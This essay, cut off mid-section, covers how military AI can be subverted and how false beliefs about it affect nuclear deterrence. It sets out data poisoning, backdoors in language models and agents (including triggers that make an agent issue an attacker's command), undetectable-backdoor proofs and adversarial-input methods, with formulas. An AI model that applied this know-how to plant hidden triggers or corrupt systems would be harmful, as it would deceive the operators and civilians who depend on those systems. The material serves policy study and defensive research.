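# Subversion of military AI and mistaken beliefs about what it can do

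## What military AI does and why deterrence depends on beliefs about it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that steers drones to software that sorts satellite photographs. Much of it does not fire weapons. Decision support systems, for example, gather data and give assessments or recommendations to analysts, commanders and, in a crisis, perhaps a head of government. Subversion is any deliberate interference by an adversary that makes such a system's outputs wrong or makes them what the adversary wants. People can also be mistaken about how good the system is, including people on the other side who have never seen it work. Both problems affect the risk of war between states with nuclear weapons, because peace among those states depends largely on what each believes the others can do.

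*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a short study from RAND, an American policy research organisation, considered both the subversion of military AI and mistaken beliefs about what it can do. It concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think AI can do as on what it can actually do.

### From sensor to decision

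*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses an example to show how an assessment takes shape. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area where an enemy is operating. The collection stage has produced satellite photographs of a site with vehicles under cover, intercepted talk between enemy commanders, and social media posts by nearby civilians about odd military movements. Anyone with a phone can add to the social media posts, even if the system's owner may control the satellites.

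Militaries use some of the data they collect to train AI systems, months or years before those systems are used on a particular case. The part of the system that recognises things, called the model, is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, such as photographs labelled "truck" or "missile launcher", measures how far each output is from the right label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can label new photographs. Any rule it uses to recognise a launcher is spread across these numbers rather than written down by a person, and even the developers can rarely read it. A fault in the examples can therefore enter the model without leaving anything an inspector would notice. Language models, which produce and analyse text, are trained in much the same way on vast amounts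 of writing, first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions.

Once training ends, software converts new photographs, intercepts and posts into numbers. The model uses these to give each site a label and usually a score for how strongly the evidence fits that label. Both the label and the score are products of training. A score of 0.9 is accurate only if roughly nine in ten labels with that score prove right, and in war nobody may find out for weeks, if ever.

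The analysts' display shows a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby, but not the calculations behind them. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks again, this time only for forces already on station. The revised option has a bigger blast, so the authorising commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. Formally they make the decision, but the list omits any site the model missed and, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the system has already framed the choice.

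Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI spreads the work of thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and that this arrangement should be judged as a whole. An adversary can likewise look for weaknesses across the whole arrangement. Geist and Lohn name hacking, tampering with training data and manipulating inputs as routes of attack. Hacking alone could allow an adversary to alter data on the way in, on the way out, or between the output and the screen.

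### Military use in late 2026

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-software company Palantir builds for the US military. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Maven lets the military search material from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest. In March 2026 the institute wrote that the system's AI was reportedly being used in the war with Iran to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them and evaluate whether a strike would be legal. Claude, Anthropic's language model, formed part of the system.

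The war, which began on 28 February 2026, multiplied Maven's users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a rise from about 50,000 people in January to over 100,000 by September. By then Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so a fault in it would affect people who once used separate tools. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026). These figures measure the speed of the strikes but not how many of the targets were the right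 ones. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The evidence on China is mostly about intentions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for help with targeting. Others were for software that would digest news, social media and business data, forecast political tension and unrest, and support strategic decisions, which is much closer to a leader's judgement in a crisis than targeting is. According to the paper, the Chinese military sees such systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, so they suggest experiments more than finished equipment. At least one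 product has since appeared in public. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources.

Russia's deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, gave an unusually direct account of the military's AI in a November 2026 interview with Sotak, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026). He described Svod, a family of linked digital services that gives troops a picture of the air, electronic and engineering situation but does not automate command. All six Russian force groupings were using it to some extent by September. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026) reports that the ministry is also introducing AI that identifies objects, recommends which to strike and suggests weapons according to speed,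 range, accuracy and cost, and that part of this is already in combat trials. Only the ministry has commented on how well any of these systems perform.

Journalists revealed Israel's systems. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the speed of AI target generation made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. States without their own systems can use commercial models. Probasco and Bresnick (2026) mention reports in *The Data Is the Target* that Iran has used such models to find and target American bases.

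These uses are outside nuclear command, and in September 2025 the retired US general Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into the systems that carry launch orders. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he considered AI's spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain" and warned that leaders facing a nuclear decision may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. A conventional targeting tool or an intelligence summary can influence that decision indirectly, through several intermediate steps.

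### Deterrence and belief

Deterrence means threatening retaliation to dissuade an adversary from attacking a state or its allies. The threat is weak if the adversary's first strike would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out, so nuclear powers keep part of their arsenal where it is hard to find, on submarines and on missile launchers that move by road or rail. The weapons that a state expects to survive a first strike and use in retaliation are its second-strike force. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate. It is hard to maintain because measures that help in one setting hurt in another. Automatic and overwhelming retaliation is the best guard against a sudden attack in peacetime, but in a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are easy to misread, Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement "a recipe for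 disaster".

Deterrence depends on what people believe. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, reckoned that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans, even though the weapons were the same.

Suppose that state A builds an AI to track state B's mobile launchers. Let *q* be the share of launchers that would survive an attack by A, and *p* the share that B thinks would survive. B has to decide whether to wait, build more missiles, launch at the first warning, or strike before it loses the chance. It bases this decision on *p*, since it can learn *q* only after an attack. If A's system is useless but B fears it, *p* is low and B behaves much as it would if the system worked. B cannot easily correct the error, because A has strong reasons to hide how the system performs. A's peaceful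 intentions do not help much either, because B cannot be sure of them and they may change.

Russia's missile programme may be an example of this. Around 2000 Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later reversed course and invested in the Sarmat, a heavy missile in a fixed silo. The Sarmat would probably not survive a first strike without active defences around it, so Russia would be tempted to launch it while an attack was still under way. Geist and Lohn trace the change to Russian anxiety about American threats to the mobile launchers, at a time when the technology for tracking such launchers was, in their words, still "forbiddingly difficult". They infer this motive from Russian conduct and debates in the Russian military press, so the case is only suggestive. It fits an older pattern, in which missile defences that did not work still fed an arms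 race.

This kind of fear can also benefit the state that causes it. If B believes that A could disarm it, A may win concessions from B in a crisis without using the system or even mentioning it. This is a large part of why states want such capabilities despite the danger.

### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017 and worked through scenarios of nuclear rivalry up to 2040, including a resurgent Russia and a Pakistani nuclear strike that forces an Indian army to withdraw. Nineteen people met in San Francisco on 25 May, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the US national laboratories. Seven described themselves as being in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Fifteen people attended the last workshop in Arlington, Virginia,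 on 9 June, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

The most telling disagreement came at the San Francisco meeting, where one group, dominated by nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second tries to detect them. This group answered that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states would be able to hide their launchers by fooling the tracking system.

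Geist and Lohn identified three camps in these exchanges. Complacents thought the problems were too complex and the data too thin for even advanced AI to upset the nuclear balance by 2040. They expected AI to fail at telling real launchers from decoys, and they thought only a machine that could outperform people generally could judge the wide range of inputs to a decision on escalation. Alarmists expected AI to upset the balance gravely, and some of them would not entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Some participants had personal experience of earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy because the results had been so inept. Alarmists also argued that a tracking system only has to look effective to make a rival fear for its second-strike force.

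Subversionists asked what an enemy could do to the AI, and such interference could make war either less or more likely. If a state is confident that it can fool the AI tracking its second-strike force, it can trust that force again, and stability returns. But if it is confident that it can fool an enemy's warning system, it may think a first strike has become possible. Because AI might be subverted, the study advised designing an AI adviser to stay secure even if an enemy obtains the algorithm.

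The camps are categories of arguments. Geist and Lohn don't say how many participants belonged to each, and the participants are anonymous. They acknowledge that the AI engineers who took part were probably more interested in safety than AI engineers in general, which may have left the Complacents underrepresented. The participants did appear to agree that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, but they disagreed about how.

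The study's picture of AI is out of date. It allowed for four futures: stagnation, steady progress, a sudden but limited jump, and superintelligence, meaning machines that hopelessly outmatch people. Its evidence of rapid progress was a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, with the computer game StarCraft as the next goal, and it treated an AI adviser on some aspects of escalation as a reasonable prospect for 2040. It does not discuss language models. Eight years later, an American targeting system was using a general-purpose language model in wartime, and the Chinese military had asked for large models to interpret world events. AI did not stagnate, and the Complacents' view that such problems are beyond machines has aged worst. Progress in AI does not by itself answer their doubts about thin data and decoys, which concern what sensors can see. Workshop participants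 also agreed that the riskiest time comes right after AI first makes a new capability possible, before anyone knows its limits well, and decision support is now at that stage.

### Four mistaken beliefs

A false belief about an AI causes harm when someone acts on it. A miscalculation is a decision to threaten, attack or hold firm that is based on a false estimate of the other side or of one's own capabilities. Four beliefs about a military AI can lead to miscalculation.

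- The owner overrates its AI. Leaders take a wrong assessment for a sound one and escalate, or stand firm, on the strength of it.
- An enemy overrates it. Fearing for its second-strike force, the enemy expands its arsenal, prepares to launch on warning, or strikes first.
- The owner wrongly supposes that the enemy overrates it. The owner presses a demand in the expectation that a frightened opponent will yield, and the opponent is not frightened.
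- An attacker overrates its own power to fool it. The attacker moves in the expectation that the AI will miss the attack or misread it, and meets the retaliation it thought it had avoided.

Geist and Lohn describe the overconfident owner, the fearful enemy and the overconfident attacker. They do not discuss an owner who wrongly assumes that its enemy fears the AI, but their study implies that this mistake is possible. They remark that a feared capability can win a crisis without being used, and a state that hopes to win this way has to guess what its opponent believes. Some of these mistakes overrate the AI, but an attacker too sure of its tricks underrates it, or at least its resistance to them. An owner may also trust a system too much while an attacker is too certain of deceiving it, so that both enter a crisis expecting to come out ahead.

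## Corrupting the training data or the model

An adversary can interfere with a military AI long before anyone uses it. One method is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. The fault becomes part of the model, so the system errs even when its sensors, software and operators work as they should. An adversary with access to the trained model can instead change its weights directly.

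### How examples become behaviour

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the examples, but it cannot check whether the labels are true. It also cannot distinguish the rule the developers intended from another rule that reduces the error equally well. If every photograph of a missile launcher in the training set shows snow, the model may learn to recognise the snow instead of the launcher.

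The simplest way to poison training data is to mislabel it. Someone with access to the training set labels pictures of launchers as trucks, and the model learns to do the same. With enough false labels, the model will misidentify launchers in general, and the developers will probably notice when they test it on pictures they have labelled themselves.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training pictures too slightly for people to notice and leaves the labels correct, so an inspector who compares each picture with its label finds nothing wrong. For example, the attacker might add a faint pattern to photographs of trucks so that the model represents them similarly to one particular launcher. Training on these photographs then teaches the model to classify that launcher as a truck.

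A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker puts the trigger, perhaps a painted symbol or an odd phrase, into some training examples and pairs it with the desired output. Ordinary test material does not contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses the term "dormant poisoning" for corruption that has no effect until a crisis or a particular signal activates it.

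### The attacker's problem

Let *D* be the developer's own training examples and *P* the examples that the attacker adds. Training turns any set of examples *S* into a model *M*(*S*), so the poisoned model is *M*(*D* ∪ *P*), where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. Let *A* be the share of the attacker's target inputs, such as photographs of launchers with a certain mark, for which a model gives the output the attacker wants. Let *C* be the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. The attacker has to

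choose *P* to make *A*(*M*(*D* ∪ *P*)) as large as possible,

while keeping |*P*| ≤ *k* and *C*(*M*(*D* ∪ *P*)) ≥ *C*(*M*(*D*)) − *ε*.

Here |*P*| is the number of added examples, *k* is the most the attacker can insert, and *ε* is the largest loss of ordinary accuracy the developer would overlook. The first condition limits the attacker's access, and the second keeps the attack hidden.

The problem is hard because *M*(*D* ∪ *P*) is the outcome of an entire training run. An outsider has neither *D* nor the developer's training recipe and cannot calculate what a given *P* will do. Researchers avoid this difficulty by acting as both attacker and developer. They create poisoned data, train a model on it and measure *A* and *C*. A real attacker may get only one attempt and may never see the result.

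### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that *k* had to be a fixed share of the training data. That would protect large language models, because they learn from so much text that even a tiny share of it is more than an attacker could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

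The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Each model learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a token being a word or part of a word. This text had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

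The implanted behaviour was harmless. The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to strings of random words, so that a model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 or 500, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, and they still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

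In the largest model's training data, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of a backdoor planted at this stage.

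Gibberish is a much simpler output than a plausible but false intelligence assessment. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to implant, and that the pattern in its own results may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. The team put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could do so. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

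A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, dealt with two of these gaps. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text on which models of up to 4 billion parameters were first trained. The backdoor survived clean post-training that turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. With a trigger of a kind that occurs naturally on the target's machines, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. An artificial trigger was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent even in the largest model. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

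This experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still issued the command some of the time when the researchers cut the poisoned text to about 500,000 tokens. So a small, fixed amount of text may also be enough to make a model take harmful actions, though less reliably.

Other results on whether poisoning survives later training are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one round of clean training switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted earlier in post-training. In an earlier experiment, summarised in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of four kinds of poison survived post-training.

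### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which suspect data becomes more dangerous when mixed with plenty of clean data. They instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from the output of another model that began as an identical copy, even if the output seems unrelated to the trait.

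A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. The copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

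Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, so the trait doesn't appear when someone asks the model for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so only the name can account for it. This works only if the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones and there are enough poisoned examples.

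The researchers found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to target recognition. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits and labelled them all as sevens. The trained classifier misread 9.8 per cent of other digits as sevens when they carried the patch. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. A military therefore cannot conclude that labelled images it has bought are safe to combine with its own just because it finds nothing wrong with a trial model trained on them. We don't know how strong the effect would be in a large military system, since the language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

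### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

Software that looks for vehicles in photographs has to find each object before naming it, which gives an attacker more to control. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to poison such software. Because there are almost no large public collections of military images, they had to build their own dataset of 1,456 photographs showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

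The researchers added a small coloured patch to some of the training photographs and changed the labels in those photographs to "military truck", so that the detector would mistake any object for a truck when the patch was in view. They tested the attack on two versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. When they poisoned 20 per cent of the training images, which they tried only with the newer version, the attack worked on at most 10 per cent of test images. When they poisoned 30 per cent, it worked on up to 28.9 per cent of test images with the older version and 39.4 per cent with the newer one.

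The highest success rate, 52.2 per cent, required poisoning 40 per cent of the images. At that level, the detector's score on clean photographs, which combines missed and false identifications, fell from 94.2 to 71.5, so its developers would probably have noticed. The detector also misidentified many photographs without the patch as trucks, often at a similar or higher rate. The false labels may therefore have caused more of the errors than the patch did. If so, the attack was closer to crude sabotage than to a working backdoor.

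Forty per cent is a far larger share than the 0.00016 per cent that was enough for a language model. But in such a small dataset it amounts to fewer than 600 images, not many more than the 250 documents that poisoned the language model. The TNO experiment cannot show whether a few hundred poisoned images would also corrupt a detector trained on millions.

The same researchers built AutoDetect, a method for finding the patches before training. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder had learned from ordinary photographs and was bad at rebuilding unusual patterns. AutoDetect divides the image into small overlapping squares and measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt each one. It flags the image if the worst square's error is larger than almost all the errors found in clean images.

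On the military photographs, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In random pairs of one poisoned and one clean image, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. An existing method for locating patches scored 0.902. AutoDetect needs some images known to be clean, but 99 were enough here.

AutoDetect's standard setting did no better than chance against patches of 10 by 10 pixels on ordinary photographs. The researchers thought such small patches might be too weak to matter, yet their own best result with 30 per cent poison came from a patch of that size. They also doubted that the method would catch poison without patches, including the subtle clean-label kind. All their patches were digital, whereas an enemy in the field would have to paint a patch on a real vehicle or attach one to it.

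### Routes into the data and the model

Geist and Lohn wrote that insiders can replace training data, hackers can switch it, and anyone can put incorrect samples into openly available collections. Insiders are the most dangerous of these to a military that keeps its data secret, because they can see the data and can remove examples as well as add them. Many developers also hire outside contractors to write or label examples, which gives a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit.

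An attacker can corrupt public data without a spy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection, more than the share that Hu and colleagues needed. This is an estimate of what is feasible, not a description of an actual attack.

Some states may already be publishing material intended to influence AI. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a group of outlets linked to Russia whose manipulated content has spread into several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect this content for training, or an AI may find it when searching for an answer. It works without a trigger, by changing what a model treats as common knowledge, and analysts who consult Wikipedia may find the AI's error repeated there. Breaking Defense reported that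 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, told a conference that every commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today". Swanson did not think the Army's own data was poisoned.

Militaries also buy or download models that others have trained. According to Liezenga and colleagues, they are adopting this civilian practice because developing such technology without outside models or data is very slow and sometimes impossible. A military may then train the model further on its own secret images, but it starts with parameters set by someone else. A backdoor in one popular model could end up in many systems built on it.

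Altering a model file is more direct than poisoning the training data. Anyone who can change the numbers in a stored model, whether at the supplier, on a download site or on the military's own servers, can change what the model does. Such a change involves no poisoned examples, so even a perfect check of the training data would miss it.

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilians who use the same data. *Year Ahead 2026*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, explains that the damage is hard to contain because civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets. Poisoned data meant for a targeting system can therefore reach infrastructure or humanitarian work. Some publications nonetheless recommend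 data poisoning, including the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), which proposes that the United States poison its adversaries' AI.

### False precedent

In the subtlest method on Geist and Lohn's list, the adversary deliberately behaves in ways that teach an AI watching it the wrong lesson. This requires no access to the data. Every record is authentic and every label is correct, so checking where the data came from will not reveal a fault.

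An article from West Point's Modern War Institute gives the example of an army that knows its enemy is collecting pictures of its armoured vehicles. The army could add a distinctive symbol, such as a red star, to some of the vehicles. A model trained on the pictures might come to rely on the star. If the army painted over the stars at the start of a war, the model might no longer recognise the vehicles.

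A state could mislead a warning system in the same way through its behaviour over several years. Suppose state B moves its launchers out of their garrisons every autumn, stops using its radios for three days and then returns its forces to base. State A's analysts correctly record each episode as an exercise. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated events, puts the chance that the next episode is an attack at (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past episodes and *a* is the number that were attacks. The estimate is 25 per cent after two exercises and no attacks, and 4.5 per cent after twenty. B has lowered the estimate without hiding anything, and it can choose a year in which to begin the same way and then attack. A real warning model would use many more signals, but it would face the same difficulty if B could repeat most of them.

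In most fields, real cases would eventually correct the error. A bank's fraud detector, for example, receives new cases of fraud every day. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange, so *a* stays at zero however long A collects data. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations, wargames and exercises might partly fill the gap, and they point out that human judgement suffers from the same lack of experience. Simulated data, however, reflects its authors' ideas about how a war would begin, which may be wrong. A model for nuclear warning would therefore be trained on peacetime behaviour, which the adversary controls, and on imagined wars. Developers also have no real attacks to test it on.

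Setting a false precedent is also difficult and risky for the adversary. B has to keep up the pattern for years without knowing which signals A collects or how A's model weighs them. Frequent exercises might also persuade A's leaders that B is preparing for war.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company training a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that the buyer cannot find, however closely they examine the model. In their example, a bank orders software for judging loan applications. The software is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the sum requested.

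Formally, honest training produces a classifier *h*, and the attacker's training produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. The holder of the key can take any input *x* and quickly find a very similar input *x*′ that *h*′ classifies differently from *x*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell *h*′ from *h*, where "efficient" excludes procedures whose running time grows so fast that they become useless for large models.

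The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector may look at. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a black-box inspector can only feed in inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box inspector also has every number in the model and all the training data.

The black-box proof applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a hidden check to the finished model, without needing the training data, and the model changes its answer if the fine details of an input form a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, an inspector would have to forge a signature, so the backdoor stays hidden as long as the signatures are secure.

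The white-box proof is more striking but much narrower, covering two simple kinds of model whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The attacker trains on the right data with the right method, but replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones. To distinguish the prepared numbers from random ones, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Nobody has proved this, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

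*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks whose numbers come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for one of the 2022 backdoors, somebody without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

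Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor avoids this problem and works in networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot detect it. The network must start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and its later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. An attacker who has the key can find two different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, and could use them to conceal a target. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but their method relies on a form of encryption far too slow for practical use.

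These proofs give a military that relies on an untrusted supplier reason to worry, but they apply much less to an outsider who plants poisoned web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted through data alone would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces.

An owner may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and Shafer proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is possible when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. Another defense, discussed in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to each input, which can mask the attacker's small changes if the defender knows their maximum size. Further training is less dependable because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it.

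### What stands in the attacker's way

Outside the laboratory, attackers rarely know the training data. A military's best images are classified, and without them it is difficult to design poison that has the intended effect and doesn't reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. According to Anthropic's account of the 250-document experiment, the main difficulty in poisoning public data is getting a page into the training set, rather than producing enough documents, because an attacker who can get one page in can make it longer.

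Retraining is another obstacle for an attacker, because militaries have to update their models as enemy equipment changes. A backdoor meant for a crisis five years away must survive every update. The experiments on language models suggest that further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but can also just weaken it or leave it almost untouched. If developers retrain from scratch on the same corrupted data, they may reintroduce the backdoor.

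The attacker also has trouble finding out whether the poisoning worked. It would have to show the trigger to the enemy's sensors and then learn how the enemy's system responded. The output is secret, and a strange result might lead the owner to investigate. Laboratory results are a poor guide, because the success rate in the TNO tests varied erratically with the size of the patch, the share of poisoned images and the version of the detector. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that finding a good combination takes trial and error, which a real attacker probably could not do unnoticed.

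These obstacles are greatest for an outsider and much smaller for a supplier, who can train the model, test the backdoor and deliver the result. Even a supplier cannot be sure what the customer will later do to the model. Hershkovitz notes that dormant poison also leaves defenders unsure whether a model or dataset is clean. In a crisis, a state that has poisoned its enemy's AI would have to decide how far to rely on an attack it has never been able to test.

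## Manipulating what a trained AI receives

An adversary who cannot access the training data or the stored model may still be able to manipulate the trained model's inputs. This leaves the model unchanged, so its owner could check every training example and parameter without finding a fault. Unlike a backdoor, the manipulation doesn't have to survive years of updates, because the attacker acts when the model's answer matters.

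### Many small changes, one large error

Let *x* be an input, such as the brightness values that make up a photograph, and let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer. The attacker wants a different answer *t*, perhaps "truck" for a photograph of a missile launcher, and looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

Here *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th number in the input, and *ε* is the most that any one number may change. If *ε* is small enough, the altered picture looks the same to a person. An attacker who only wants the system to miss the launcher can accept any wrong answer, which makes the search easier.

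A very simple model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it takes 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds the results. A positive total means "launcher" and a negative one means "truck". The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. A launcher that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is classified as a truck, although no input has moved by more than one per cent of its range.

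Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. Its typical effect is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. A model can therefore pass a test with dust, haze or a grainy sensor and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger. The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to that number and the effect of noise only in proportion to its square root. Even a small colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers.

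Most real image models behave roughly like a simple sum when the picture changes only slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each pixel value would shift the model's answer. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training, but they use it to adjust the model's parameters instead of the picture. The attacker changes the picture in small steps and repeats the calculation after each one, because the effect of each pixel value can shift as the picture changes.

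### Attacks that carry over to other models

An enemy will rarely have a copy of a classified model, but it can train a substitute for the same task and design an attack against that. The attack often works on the classified model too, because models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on many of the same visual features.

In the simple model above, suppose the attacker knows only the weights of a substitute, which have the same sign as the real ones for 750 of the 1,000 inputs. Then 750 changes push the total down and 250 push it up, so it falls by 0.5, half as much as in an attack with full knowledge. If the signs agree for only 600 inputs, the total still falls by 0.2, about six times the typical effect of random noise. The attacker can make up some of the loss by using larger changes, or by designing the attack against several substitutes at once so that it depends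 on the clues they share.

An attack is easier to develop when a military builds on a model that anyone can download, because the attacker can start from the same one. An attacker can also learn how a model works by querying it repeatedly, as Shaza Arif explains in The Forge, an online publication of Australia's Department of Defence. This is practical against a commercial service but much harder against a system on a classified network. An attacker who cannot query the target also cannot find out in advance whether an attack developed on another model will work on it.

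### Printed patterns outdoors

An attacker can change individual pixels only with access to the picture after the camera has taken it. In the field, the attacker can usually alter only the scene, and the alteration must still fool the AI despite the effects of printing, lighting, viewing angle, distance and the camera.

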